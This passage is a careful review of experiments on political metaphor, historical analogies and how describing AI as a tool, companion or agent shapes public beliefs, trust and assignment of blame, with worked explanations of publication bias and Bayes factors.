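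Framing in general seems to have more influence than metaphor alone. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on different types of political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. Effects on behaviour were negligible, and effects were small in studies with competing frames.

### What the averages hide

Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which is known as publication bias. Suppose a metaphor has a true effect of 0.14 and a researcher tests it on 100 people per group. The result will be statistically significant in the expected direction only if the measured effect is at least 0.28, twice the true effect, and the chance of that is about one in six. If journals publish only such results, the published average will be at least double the true effect.

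Several checks for this bias in the political meta-analysis gave mixed results. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Studies in journals averaged 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .07). But a method for estimating how many studies are missing found only one, and adding it left the average at 0.11. The pattern of p-values also gave no sign that researchers had reworked their data until they reached significance. The meta-analysts concluded that the true effect could be smaller than their estimate.

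Student samples look like less of a problem. About a third of the political studies used students, and their results did not differ detectably from the rest. Results from laboratory and online studies did not differ detectably either. But with effects this small, comparing subsets of studies can easily miss a real difference. Too few studies recorded participants' politics or political knowledge to test whether either mattered.

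A more serious gap is that the average cannot show whether an effect lasts, because the researchers used only the first measurement when an experiment had measured opinion several times. None of the 91 studies measured actual political behaviour, such as voting.

Experimenters also choose metaphors they expect to work, and often test them first. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, tested their phrases on 60 people and improved them before their first experiment. The average effect of metaphors selected this way may be larger than the effect of one that a campaigner comes up with on a deadline.

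There is also reason to suspect the opposite, because metaphors in experiments tend to be milder than those in real politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 109 studies, which were either critical analyses of political language or experiments and similar research that recorded people's responses. The metaphors in the critical analyses were typically more negative and extreme, and the scholars who studied them typically reported strong effects. The reviewers thought that both the harsher metaphors and the difference in methods could partly explain this. An interpretation of a speech is weak evidence of its effect on an audience, because no control group heard a milder version.

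Harsher metaphors can also backfire. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Hart in which readers became more favourable to immigration after reading a far-right message against it that spoke of a "plague" of immigrants "swarming" into the country. An average effect near zero can therefore include both metaphors that persuade readers and metaphors that backfire.

Researchers usually describe this spread with a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new study will probably fall. It is wider than a confidence interval, which reflects only uncertainty about the average. A rough calculation from the political meta-analysis's published figures, treating its studies as equally precise, gives a 95 percent prediction interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. By that estimate, roughly one new study in five would have a true effect in the wrong direction.

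Other choices about how to write a message show the same pattern. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. For a typical choice, the average difference was about r = 0.10, and the prediction intervals included effects in both directions. The researchers stress that these figures compare two versions of a message, rather than a message with no message at all.

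### Conditions said to strengthen the effect

Advocates of metaphor often cite a much larger effect from the first meta-analysis. Sopory and Dillard reported that the correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single, novel metaphor early, did not extend it, and applied it to a familiar target. That is a d of about 0.93, enough to raise support from 50 to 82 percent.

Such an effect would be extraordinary, and there is good reason to doubt it. The researchers tested seven possible influences across a few dozen experiments, so few studies can have met all these conditions at once, and in a small collection the subset with the largest effect is often there partly by luck. Some of Steen's crime texts came close to meeting all the conditions, yet neither metaphor did better than the word "problem". O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that, across message choices in general, differences stayed small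 and inconsistent even after accounting for several such conditions.

Of the six theories that Sopory and Dillard compared, their results best supported the idea that a metaphor helps people organize the information in a message. A metaphor can do this more easily if it comes first, which could plausibly explain the effect of early placement. The direct evidence on placement is limited to the two small crime experiments.

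Findings about familiarity are easy to misreport because either the source or the target of a metaphor can be familiar. Sopory and Dillard's condition was a familiar *target*, and Van Stee also found that effects varied with how well people knew the target. Flusberg and colleagues recommend a familiar *source* with a clear structure that readers can apply to the target. This makes sense, since people can't draw conclusions from a source they know nothing about, but the recommendation rests more on theories of how people understand metaphors than on any pooled estimate. Nuclear weapons are a familiar source, but AI is a less familiar target than crime, so the figure of 0.42 would not apply to AI even if the figure were sound.

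The advice not to extend a metaphor conflicts with later experiments. In one that Flusberg and colleagues describe, people read that Democrats and Republicans were either "fighting a battle" or "playing political theater", then chose between two ways to change the culture in Washington. The options were to end round-the-clock media coverage of politicians, which suits the theatre metaphor, or to make politicians acknowledge their common obligations, which suits the battle metaphor. Across four such problems, the option that matched the metaphor had an advantage of 7.8 percent when the options used plain wording and 13.4 percent when they continued the metaphor, as in "Close the curtain" or "Bring a truce".

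These results may not contradict the meta-analysis, because Sopory and Dillard compared metaphors with literal messages, while the later experiments compared two metaphors with each other and used them in the wording of the answers. A campaigner can word a proposal to match a metaphor, but an opponent or a polling company may describe it in plain language.

Novelty has been tested most directly. Ahrens and colleagues wrote three versions of an opinion article urging the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two invented countries. One version said the region would be "trapped" in war (a conventional metaphor), another "entangled" in it (a novel metaphor) and the third "involved" in it (literal). In the first experiment, with 331 people, readers of the novel metaphors rated the article's quality higher than readers of the literal version. Agreement with sending troops was highest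 after the conventional metaphors, averaging 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.36 after the novel metaphors and 5.27 after the literal text. These differences could plausibly be due to chance.

The researchers instead emphasize indirect effects. In the first experiment, novel metaphors led people to think better of the text, and people who thought better of the text also rated the policy more favourably. Two further experiments, with 301 and 608 people and a shorter article, did not reproduce that route. In those experiments, readers found the metaphors novel, which led them to like the text more and, through that, to support the policy more. The evidence for the last step is weak in both accounts, because the researchers randomly assigned the wording but not how much people liked the article. People who already favour intervention may enjoy an article that agrees with them.

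In an earlier study that Ahrens and colleagues built on, readers found novel metaphors less apt, which lowered their opinion of the text. A "novel" metaphor in these experiments used an unusual word for a familiar comparison. "Entangled" and "trapped" both present war as something that holds people captive, so the results provide little evidence about whether an entirely new comparison would be more persuasive.

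## Experiments on historical analogies and policy metaphors

Experiments with analogies to Munich, Vietnam or Chernobyl are closer to the AI case than the studies of metaphors such as "crime is a virus", because comparing AI with nuclear weapons or tobacco also refers to past decisions that turned out well or badly. Most of the analogy experiments concern foreign policy, where politicians have long defended one war by comparing it with another.

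Munich and Vietnam come up again and again. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he started a world war a year later, so people usually mention it to argue that a country should stand up to an aggressor early. Vietnam usually comes up as a reason for the United States to stay out of a war it can't win.

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) tested whether a resemblance to the past affects judgment even when it is irrelevant. He gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which a totalitarian country threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, and others read one that recalled Vietnam. The details had no bearing on the right decision, but students who read the Second World War version were more likely to recommend intervention. In the same paper, 14 sportswriters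 and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

All three samples are very small. Even with 21 students in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, several times the average effects in the meta-analyses.

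### How people line up two wars

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Americans who wanted to fight compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and those who didn't compared the Gulf to Vietnam. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that the United States "went to war over an analogy". They studied how people interpret such an analogy, but didn't test whether it led to the war.

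On their account, a person using an analogy recalls a past event, matches its parts to those of the present situation, draws conclusions from the match, and checks them against what they know of the present. Superficial features strongly influence which event people recall, which may explain why irrelevant details affected Gilovich's students. When a politician names the event, the audience doesn't have to recall one, so the analogy's effect depends mostly on the matching, which psychologists call structural mapping.

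When people map one situation onto another, they usually match the parts consistently. If they match "Iraq attacked Kuwait" with "Germany attacked Poland", for example, they should also match Iraq with Germany and Kuwait with Poland. People also prefer to give each country or person a single counterpart, to match things that are similar in meaning, and to keep any match they consider especially important or have assumed from the start. When these preferences conflict, people settle on the set of matches that satisfies them best overall. Spellman and Holyoak used a computer model that worked this way to predict how people would interpret the Gulf analogy.

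The United States of 1991 was hard to place in the analogy because it had two plausible counterparts. The obvious one was the United States of the 1940s, with George Bush corresponding to Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt's America went to war only after Japan bombed it. The other was Britain, because Bush led the early opposition to Hussein as Winston Churchill had led the opposition to Hitler. The model allowed either answer, but predicted that people who matched Bush with Roosevelt would match the United States with its 1940s self, and that people who matched him with Churchill would match it with Britain.

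On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Hussein was Hitler and to name counterparts for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush. The table shows the answers of the 42 students who named suitable counterparts for all of these, with or without one for Saudi Arabia.

| | United States matched to the wartime United States | United States matched to Britain |
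|---|---|---|
| Bush matched to Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched to Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 students chose a leader and the country he led. If the two choices had been unrelated, only about 22 would have done so. The choice also affected the rest of the analogy. Of the 16 students who matched the United States to the wartime United States and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, eight matched Saudi Arabia to Britain. None of the seven who had already matched the United States to Britain did so.

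People can therefore agree that Hussein is Hitler and still disagree about America's role. If America is Britain, it has to resist before others do, whereas Roosevelt's America could supply its allies and join the fighting later. The survey doesn't show which reading makes people more willing to fight, because Spellman and Holyoak analyzed only the students' matches, not their opinions about the war.

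Of the 80 students missing from the table, 41 gave no counterpart for Bush, the United States or both, and in nearly every case Bush was the one missing. Some may not have known who led the Allies, and others may have decided that nobody fitted, since the instructions allowed "none" as an answer. Either way, about a third of the students left out a central part of an analogy that was widespread in the news.

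### When a president cites history

The working paper *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans that tested whether historical analogies change opinion. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and how a US president responded. In the control version, the president announced his policy without justifying it; in the others, he defended the same policy with a historical analogy. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether he had chosen the best strategy.

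The first experiment had 1,166 participants and two scenarios. In one, the president sent the military to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and cited Munich. In the other, he blockaded a Chinese base in Panama and cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when an American naval blockade seemed to work against the Soviet Union.

The second experiment had 1,809 participants. In one scenario, the president intervened in Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, an ethnic minority, from mass killing, and he cited the Bosnian War of the 1990s. In the other, he bombed Iran's nuclear facilities but decided against overthrowing its government, and cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War of 1899 to 1902.

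Across all three experiments, an analogy raised the average rating by 0.2 points and the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The second effect is larger than the roughly 4 points that the political meta-analysis implies for metaphors. But the meta-analysis compared metaphors with literal versions of the same message, while these experiments compared a president who used an analogy with one who gave no reasons. Anyone who cites Munich is also arguing that an aggressor who gets his way will want more, and that argument could persuade people without any mention of Munich.

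The third experiment, with 1,469 people, partly separated the two. It repeated the Taiwan scenario with two extra versions. In one, the president said he was following his gut, and in the other he said he was following the advice of experts from the Defense and State Departments. Both versions included the argument behind the Munich analogy, that China had expansionist goals and that success in Taiwan would encourage further conquests.

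The Munich analogy improved the rating by about 0.34 points compared with no justification. It also did better than citing the president's gut feeling (p = .034), but not detectably better or worse than citing experts (p = .413). With about 370 people in each group, the experiment had only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points, so either the analogy or the experts may still be slightly better. For a speechwriter, an analogy is therefore a reasonable way to support an argument, but citing experts may work just as well.

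Analogies improved people's views of the president more than their views of his policy. They increased the share of people who saw him as competent, intelligent and knowledgeable about history by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for believing the policy would succeed and 5.8 for believing its benefits would exceed its costs. A listener who knows little about Munich may still conclude that a president who mentions it is well informed. If so, some of the effect depends on having an identifiable speaker, and the same analogy might have less effect in an anonymous leaflet. In the first experiment, however, analogies did not detectably increase approval of the president or support for re-electing him.

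An analogy also has to support the policy it is meant to defend. The Bosnian analogy raised the rating by 0.30 points, but the two analogies in the Iran scenario had almost no effect (0.02 points on average). The president used Vietnam and the Philippines to explain why he would not overthrow the Iranian government. A reader could accept that lesson and still think bombing Iran was a mistake. Blair and colleagues consider this the likely explanation, but they had not set out to test it, and the scenarios differ in many other ways.

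### Does the audience need to know the event?

If people use an analogy by applying what they know about the past, the analogy should work better when they know the event. Blair and colleagues tested this in the Iran scenario with analogies to the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War that were worded identically except for the names. Fewer than 7 percent of participants said they were not at all familiar with the Vietnam War, compared with more than half for the Philippine–American War.

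Participants who read about Vietnam were somewhat more confident that the policy would succeed and thought better of the president. On the main question, whether he had chosen the best strategy, their ratings were only 0.08 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.18. This is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity, because neither analogy improved the policy's rating. A fairer test would compare a famous event with an obscure one when both clearly support the same policy.

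A famous event would not obviously be more persuasive than an obscure one, because most people have already heard the lesson of Vietnam, while an obscure event gives them new information. The president in these experiments also explained the lesson he drew, so someone who had never heard of the Philippine–American War could still follow his argument. That person would get nothing from a bare warning about "another Philippines". Knowledge of the source probably matters more when the speaker leaves the audience to draw the conclusion.

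People might find an analogy to an event more persuasive if they lived through it. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in Chile by Thaler, Mueller and Mosinger (2023), who compared current police violence with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. People who had lived under Pinochet reacted more strongly to the comparison. But in their own experiments, Blair and colleagues detected no difference between older and younger Americans' reactions to analogies. Memories of a dictatorship at home may be a special case.

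It also didn't seem to matter whether the past event was a success or a failure. In one version of the Bosnian analogy, the president said that American intervention had saved thousands of lives, and in another he said that it had come too late to save thousands. Blair and colleagues had expected the failure to be more persuasive, because people tend to give more weight to bad events than to good ones, but the two versions had similar effects on how people rated the president's strategy.

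### What people know about the present case

An invented crisis in 2030 is new to every reader, but some people already know a good deal about real disputes, and an analogy may affect them less. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) studied this in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, with four experiments on 1,282 people, mostly Belgian, French and British. Participants read about a past event and its "lesson", then answered questions about a current event. They were not told that the two were alike, so they had to draw any analogy themselves.

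The first two experiments concerned the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Participants read an explanation of the Second World War that blamed either the harsh treatment of Germany in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles or the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. They then read a fictional news article in which the United States had been either uncompromising or conciliatory towards Iran, and estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for military or civilian purposes. If participants applied the historical lesson to Iran, those who read the Versailles text should have expected more trouble after a harsh American policy, and those who read the Munich text should have expected more after a conciliatory one.

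Neither experiment found this pattern among participants as a whole. In the first, with 132 Belgian students, it appeared only among those who said they knew little about Iran and the news. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so they repeated the experiment with 392 people in Britain. The lesson's effect depended significantly on knowledge in the second experiment, but not quite in the first (p = .058). In the second, people who knew little leaned towards the lesson and people who knew more leaned against it, though neither tendency was significant by itself.

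The third experiment, with 361 people, varied only the reported outcome of the past event. Participants read about American airstrikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. One version said the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other said they had prevented something worse. Everyone then predicted whether Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State would succeed.

Ghilani and colleagues report that people who thought the earlier strikes had backfired were more pessimistic about Italy's (p = .006). The published averages, adjusted for people's initial expectations, differ by about 4 points in the predicted direction on a scale from −100 to 100. But the unadjusted averages differ by 8 points in the opposite direction, which is confusing because the two groups started with nearly the same expectations. Anyone who wants to rely on this result should first check it against the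 public data.

The fourth experiment compared Catalonia's independence referendum with Kosovo's and found no effect among its 397 participants. Across all four experiments, the combined effect was d = 0.08 in the predicted direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation and close to zero among those who knew more.

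This is suggestive but not strong evidence that analogies have more influence on people who know less about the present case. The combined figure includes the experiment that gave the researchers the idea, and the difference falls just short of significance under a method that allows the true effect to vary between experiments. Most of the measures of knowledge were also self-reported. When the researchers used true-or-false questions in the fourth experiment, knowledge made no difference, but the analogies in that experiment had no effect that knowledge could have changed.

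Blair and colleagues found no sign that people who knew less about foreign policy were easier to persuade. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who follows the news could have had a settled opinion about Iran's nuclear programme in 2016, while nobody could have one about an invented invasion in 2030. The other difference, that the presidents in Blair's experiment stated both the comparison and its conclusion, may help explain why its effects were larger.

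### When people have already taken sides

Nuclear power is a harder test, because Americans have argued about it for decades and Republicans have consistently supported it more than Democrats have. On 26 April 2011, the 25th anniversary of the Chernobyl disaster and six weeks after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Greenpeace put up a banner in New York's Grand Central Station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant in New York State. The conference paper *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) tested whether such comparisons turn people against nuclear power in general.

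The Marist Poll interviewed 2,544 American adults in August and December 2015. It split them into four groups. The first group answered questions about nuclear power with no introduction. The second heard a short description of the Fukushima disaster before the questions. The third heard the same description with a comparison to Chernobyl, and the fourth heard it with a comparison to Three Mile Island, the site of an American accident in 1979.

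None of the introductions made respondents as a whole more likely to call nuclear power unsafe or to oppose it. Their answers didn't differ significantly by which accident they heard about, although Boscarino had expected Three Mile Island to have the strongest effect because it happened in the United States. The introductions did slightly reduce the share who said they were unsure.

Republicans who heard about an accident were more favorable to nuclear power, the opposite of what Boscarino expected. Among them, 75 percent called it safe, compared with 65 percent of Republicans who heard no introduction (p = .021), and 49 percent strongly supported it, compared with 35 percent. Democrats and Independents showed no significant change. Boscarino suggests that Republicans were defending an opinion they already held, as people often do when they hear an argument against their side.

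The introductions said that some people thought the disaster showed the dangers of nuclear power, while others thought nuclear power was still a reliable, domestic source of energy. A simpler possible explanation is that Republicans responded to this second argument, which the control group never heard. Comparing people who heard only about Fukushima with those who also heard about Chernobyl or Three Mile Island isolates the effect of the analogy, and that comparison showed no significant difference in the sample as a whole.

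People who lived within 50 miles of a nuclear plant did become more cautious. After hearing about an accident, 28 percent wanted the country to use more nuclear power, compared with 34 percent of those who heard no introduction, and 29 percent wanted its use to stay the same, compared with 17 percent. Boscarino had predicted a weaker effect near plants because people there are used to them. Separate tests by party, age and distance will produce some differences by chance, so both this result and the one for Republicans need repeating.

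The Chilean experiment offers some support for the idea that existing opinions limit an analogy's effect. Blair and colleagues report that the comparison with Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it, such as those on the left.

In the invented foreign crises, by contrast, analogies worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans, except that the Bosnia analogy seemed to have less effect on Republicans. Whether the president belonged to the participant's own party made no detectable difference, but the test was imprecise. Its margin of error in the first experiment was about 0.27 points, larger than the average effect of an analogy, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

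### Budgets, bathtubs and wars

Analogies in domestic policy often draw on everyday life instead of history. Politicians who want to cut public spending often compare the government to a household that must live within its means. Blair and colleagues count Barnes and Hicks's (2022) experiment on this comparison among the studies that found weak or no effects. They count another experiment, on support for health care reform (Barabas, Carter and Shan 2020), among those that found an effect. Before running their own experiments, Blair and colleagues judged that most of the existing evidence pointed to weak or no effects.

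The household comparison may have little effect on voters because they have heard it so often. It also gives them no new information about public finances, and someone who knows that governments can borrow for decades will see where the comparison fails.

An analogy is more likely to change minds if it explains how something works. Boscarino describes an experiment by Guy and colleagues (2013) in which participants read a comparison between carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere and water filling a bathtub. More people supported immediate action on climate change after reading it. The water keeps rising as long as more comes in than drains out, even if someone turns the tap down a little. Carbon dioxide can likewise keep accumulating while emissions fall. The comparison can correct the mistaken belief that a small cut in emissions would lower the total, while the phrase "climate crisis"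 conveys alarm without explaining this.

War metaphors mostly supply a label, but the label can have implications of its own. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) found that Americans who read about a "war" against climate change saw the problem as more urgent and risky, and said they were more willing to change their behaviour, than those who read about a "race". Both metaphors call for effort, but a war also has an enemy and casualties, and losing one is usually worse than losing a race.

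The same associations can make people less willing to limit their own behavior. In *The War on Prevention* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to cut down on things that raise their risk, such as alcohol, without making them more willing to take other precautions. People think of attacking an enemy, and drinking less doesn't resemble an attack. Talk of fighting cancer may therefore work better in an appeal for research money than in advice about drinking.

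## Experiments that describe AI as a tool, machine, companion or agent

Most people know much less about how an AI system works than the people who read about Addison knew about crime, so the way someone describes AI may influence them more. Critics of anthropomorphic language, which gives an AI system human abilities or traits ("the model thinks"), argue that it makes people trust AI too much, or blame the software instead of the company behind it. The FrameWorks Institute, which researches public communication, advises against it. Researchers have tested these claims by describing the same technology in different ways.

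### A travel assistant described as a toddler

Two years before ChatGPT, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reported an experiment in which 260 people planned a holiday by chatting with what they thought was a bot. Customer-service workers typed the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the bot to each person.

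In the main study, with 140 people, the introduction said that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group read no metaphor. Before the chat, people expected the toddler and teenager bots to be less useful than the executive and professional ones, but afterwards they preferred the toddler and teenager bots. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.25 out of 5 among people who had read about a toddler or teenager, and 3.42 among those who had read about an executive or professional. With 56 people in each group, this difference of 0.83 points (d of about 0.7) has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points.

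The researchers detected no difference in the kinds of words people used in the chats. They concluded that people judged the bot against their expectations, so the same competent help seemed impressive from a "toddler" and ordinary from a "professional". The remaining 120 people tested a wider range of metaphors, and only "toddler" had a clear advantage. The benefit probably also depends on the bot being good, because a bot that made a toddler's mistakes would have confirmed the low expectations.

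The pattern reversed among another 80 people who only read the descriptions. Their interest in trying the bot averaged 2.95 out of 5 for the two competent characters and 1.5 for the other two. A metaphor can therefore have opposite effects on people who only read about a system and people who go on to use it. In 2020, most people who read about conversational AI had little experience to compare with the description. Many readers now use a chatbot regularly, so the older results may not apply to them.

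### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes long, about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. In the one section that differed, the first video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they produce text, the second presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

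In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The table shows the average ratings for three groups of capacities.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
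| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each, while the machine and tool videos had no clear effect on any of the ratings. The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own. They still did not think of LLMs as people, since an emotional rating of 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale.

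Trust in what LLMs produce averaged 4.31 out of 7 among viewers of the companion video and 4.77 among viewers of the tool video. If human-like descriptions generally increased trust, the companion group should have had the higher average.

An earlier study also gives little support to the worry about trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 AI products and showed them to 954 people in pairs, such as two health apps. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in human-like terms and the other in plainer terms, then asked people which one they would trust more. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description.

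The result varied with the product and the kind of wording. In the first of the two rounds, people chose the human-like version 57 percent of the time when it described the product as thinking or knowing. Only two of the eight pairs in that round used this wording, so the preference may have been due as much to those products as to the words.

### From beliefs to behaviour

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, and the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. They also tested whether the videos changed how people use an LLM. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities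 have banned diving there.

The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74 and 77 percent of the time in all four groups. People were good at noticing contradictions. They agreed with 85 percent of Theta's consistent responses but only 62 percent of the inconsistent ones. The machine video seems to have strengthened this tendency, since its viewers agreed with just 57 percent of the inconsistent responses. The researchers had planned to test for this kind of difference, which makes it more credible than an unplanned finding, but it is still a single result from one task.

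Using Theta, an unreliable chatbot, for a few minutes also evidently weakened the video's effect on beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the capacities after answering the questions gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them first (5.41 against 5.83). There was a similar drop among people who had watched the tool video.

These results reflect the effects of whole messages. The companion video made different claims from the other two, and viewers who rated LLMs as more capable may simply have believed what it said.

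### Blaming the AI or the company

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. 122 students read a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several patients ended up in hospital and one died. In one version, the AI was the grammatical agent that "tried" to give accurate advice and later "made an error". In the other, the AI was an instrument created by a company, and it "generated" the recommendation. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

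The wording made no difference to the AI's average rating, which was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. But the effect of the wording depended on how much experience the students said they had with AI (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Those with little experience held the AI more responsible when it was the agent, while those with more experience tended to hold it less responsible. The researchers suggest that people who have no clear idea of how AI works take one from the text.

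The researchers cite two earlier robot experiments that fit this explanation. Factory workers thought a robot was more human-like if the text named it Paul and said it waited patiently during their lunch break. Technology students, who presumably knew more about robots, did not, although the two experiments also differed in their methods.

The evidence from the students is weak, however. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an overall difference of at least about half a standard deviation, and showing that an effect differs between two kinds of reader usually takes many more people. The researchers argued that their sample was large enough because the estimated effect had hardly changed over the last fifteen participants, but adding fifteen people to a sample of more than 100 rarely changes an estimate much, whether or not it is accurate. The "more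 experienced" students weren't experts, since half of the sample rated their own experience at 10 out of 100 or lower.

The paper also reports that students blamed the company less when the AI was the agent, but this effect comes from a statistical model that also takes experience into account. The company's average blame rating was higher when the AI was the agent (72) than when it was an instrument (69). The effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it would matter in court, where some companies have already argued that they aren't liable for what their AI says.

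The two stories differ in meaning as well as grammar. "Made an error" means that somebody was at fault, and "tried" suggests an intention. A stricter test would keep the verbs and change only the subject of the sentence.

### Human-like wording in ordinary articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent wording experiment and the one closest to the debate about AI risk. The researchers collected responses from 900 Americans between January and May 2026 and analysed 815, excluding mainly people who had done badly on a reading test. No participant had a background in computer science.

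Participants read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles, either about LLMs or about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. In the human-like version, they used verbs that suggest a mind and made the AI the one who acts. In the other, they used more technical verbs or presented the AI as something people use. One article describes a model that suddenly succeeded at addition after failing for a long time. In the human-like version, models struggle and then "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on", while in the other, the model's accuracy stays low and then improves.

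Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five topics:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers
- how well safety testing works
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The researchers turned the answers into 13 measures and compared how much each one changed for readers of each version. Comparing changes was important because the groups started at different levels. On the question about society, the group assigned the human-like text about LLMs averaged 2.20 before reading, and the other group averaged 1.84. Anyone who looked only at the final answers could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the wording.

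Human-like wording had no clear effect on any of the 13 measures for either technology. The closest result was about teaching. After reading the human-like text about LLMs, 34 percent of people expected AI to be at least as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years, up from 30 percent before, while the other version produced no such rise. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052), and with so many comparisons, one result like this is likely to appear by chance.

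The researchers also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read the text that described LLMs in human-like terms did not use more human-like language than those who had read the plainer text.

### What a Bayes factor measures

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between a study that shows an effect to be negligible and one that is too small to show anything. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

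BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A value of 8 means the data were eight times as probable under "no effect" as under "some effect". It does not mean that "no effect" is eight times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. By convention, values from 3 to 10 count as moderate evidence for no effect, and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values below 1/3 favour an effect, and those between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive.

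The hypothesis that there is some effect can't be used to predict results without an assumption about how large the effect might be. Hou and colleagues assumed that the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. On a five-point scale, that is half a point.

The question about AI's effect on society shows how this works. With both technologies combined, people who read the human-like versions changed their answers by about 0.025 points more than the others did. The published Bayes factor implies that this estimate has a standard error of about 0.055. If the wording has no effect, estimates should therefore form a narrow bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.055. If it has an effect of the assumed kind, they should form a much wider one, with a standard deviation of √(0.5²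 + 0.055²) ≈ 0.503. The Bayes factor is the height of the narrow curve at 0.025 divided by the height of the wide one:

BF₀₁ ≈ (0.503 / 0.055) × e^(−0.10) ≈ 8.3

The published value is 8.21. The data support "no effect" better because that hypothesis predicted a result close to zero, while the alternative spread its predictions over a wide range, most of it far from the observed result.

When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. One measure is an average of six others, so these results are not all independent.

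The result also depends heavily on the assumed size of the effect. The researchers repeated the analysis for each technology with a narrower and a wider range of possible effects. The table shows how many of the 13 measures gave at least moderate evidence for no effect.

| Assumed range of effects | LLMs | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 2 | 3 |
| As published | 7 | 10 |
| One and a half times as wide | 10 | 12 |

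No measure gave even moderate evidence for an effect under any of the three assumptions, and Hou and colleagues consider the results generally consistent. But with the narrowest range, most of the evidence against an effect also becomes inconclusive. The published range allows for large effects and assigns only about a one-in-six chance to an effect smaller than a tenth of a point. If one instead assumes effects of around a tenth of a point, which is closer to what the meta-analyses of metaphor would suggest, the Bayes factor for the question about society falls from 8 to about 2.

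### How small an effect could the study have detected?

Rearranging the earlier sample-size formula gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size has an 80 percent chance of detecting. Here d measures the effect relative to the spread of the *changes* in people's answers.

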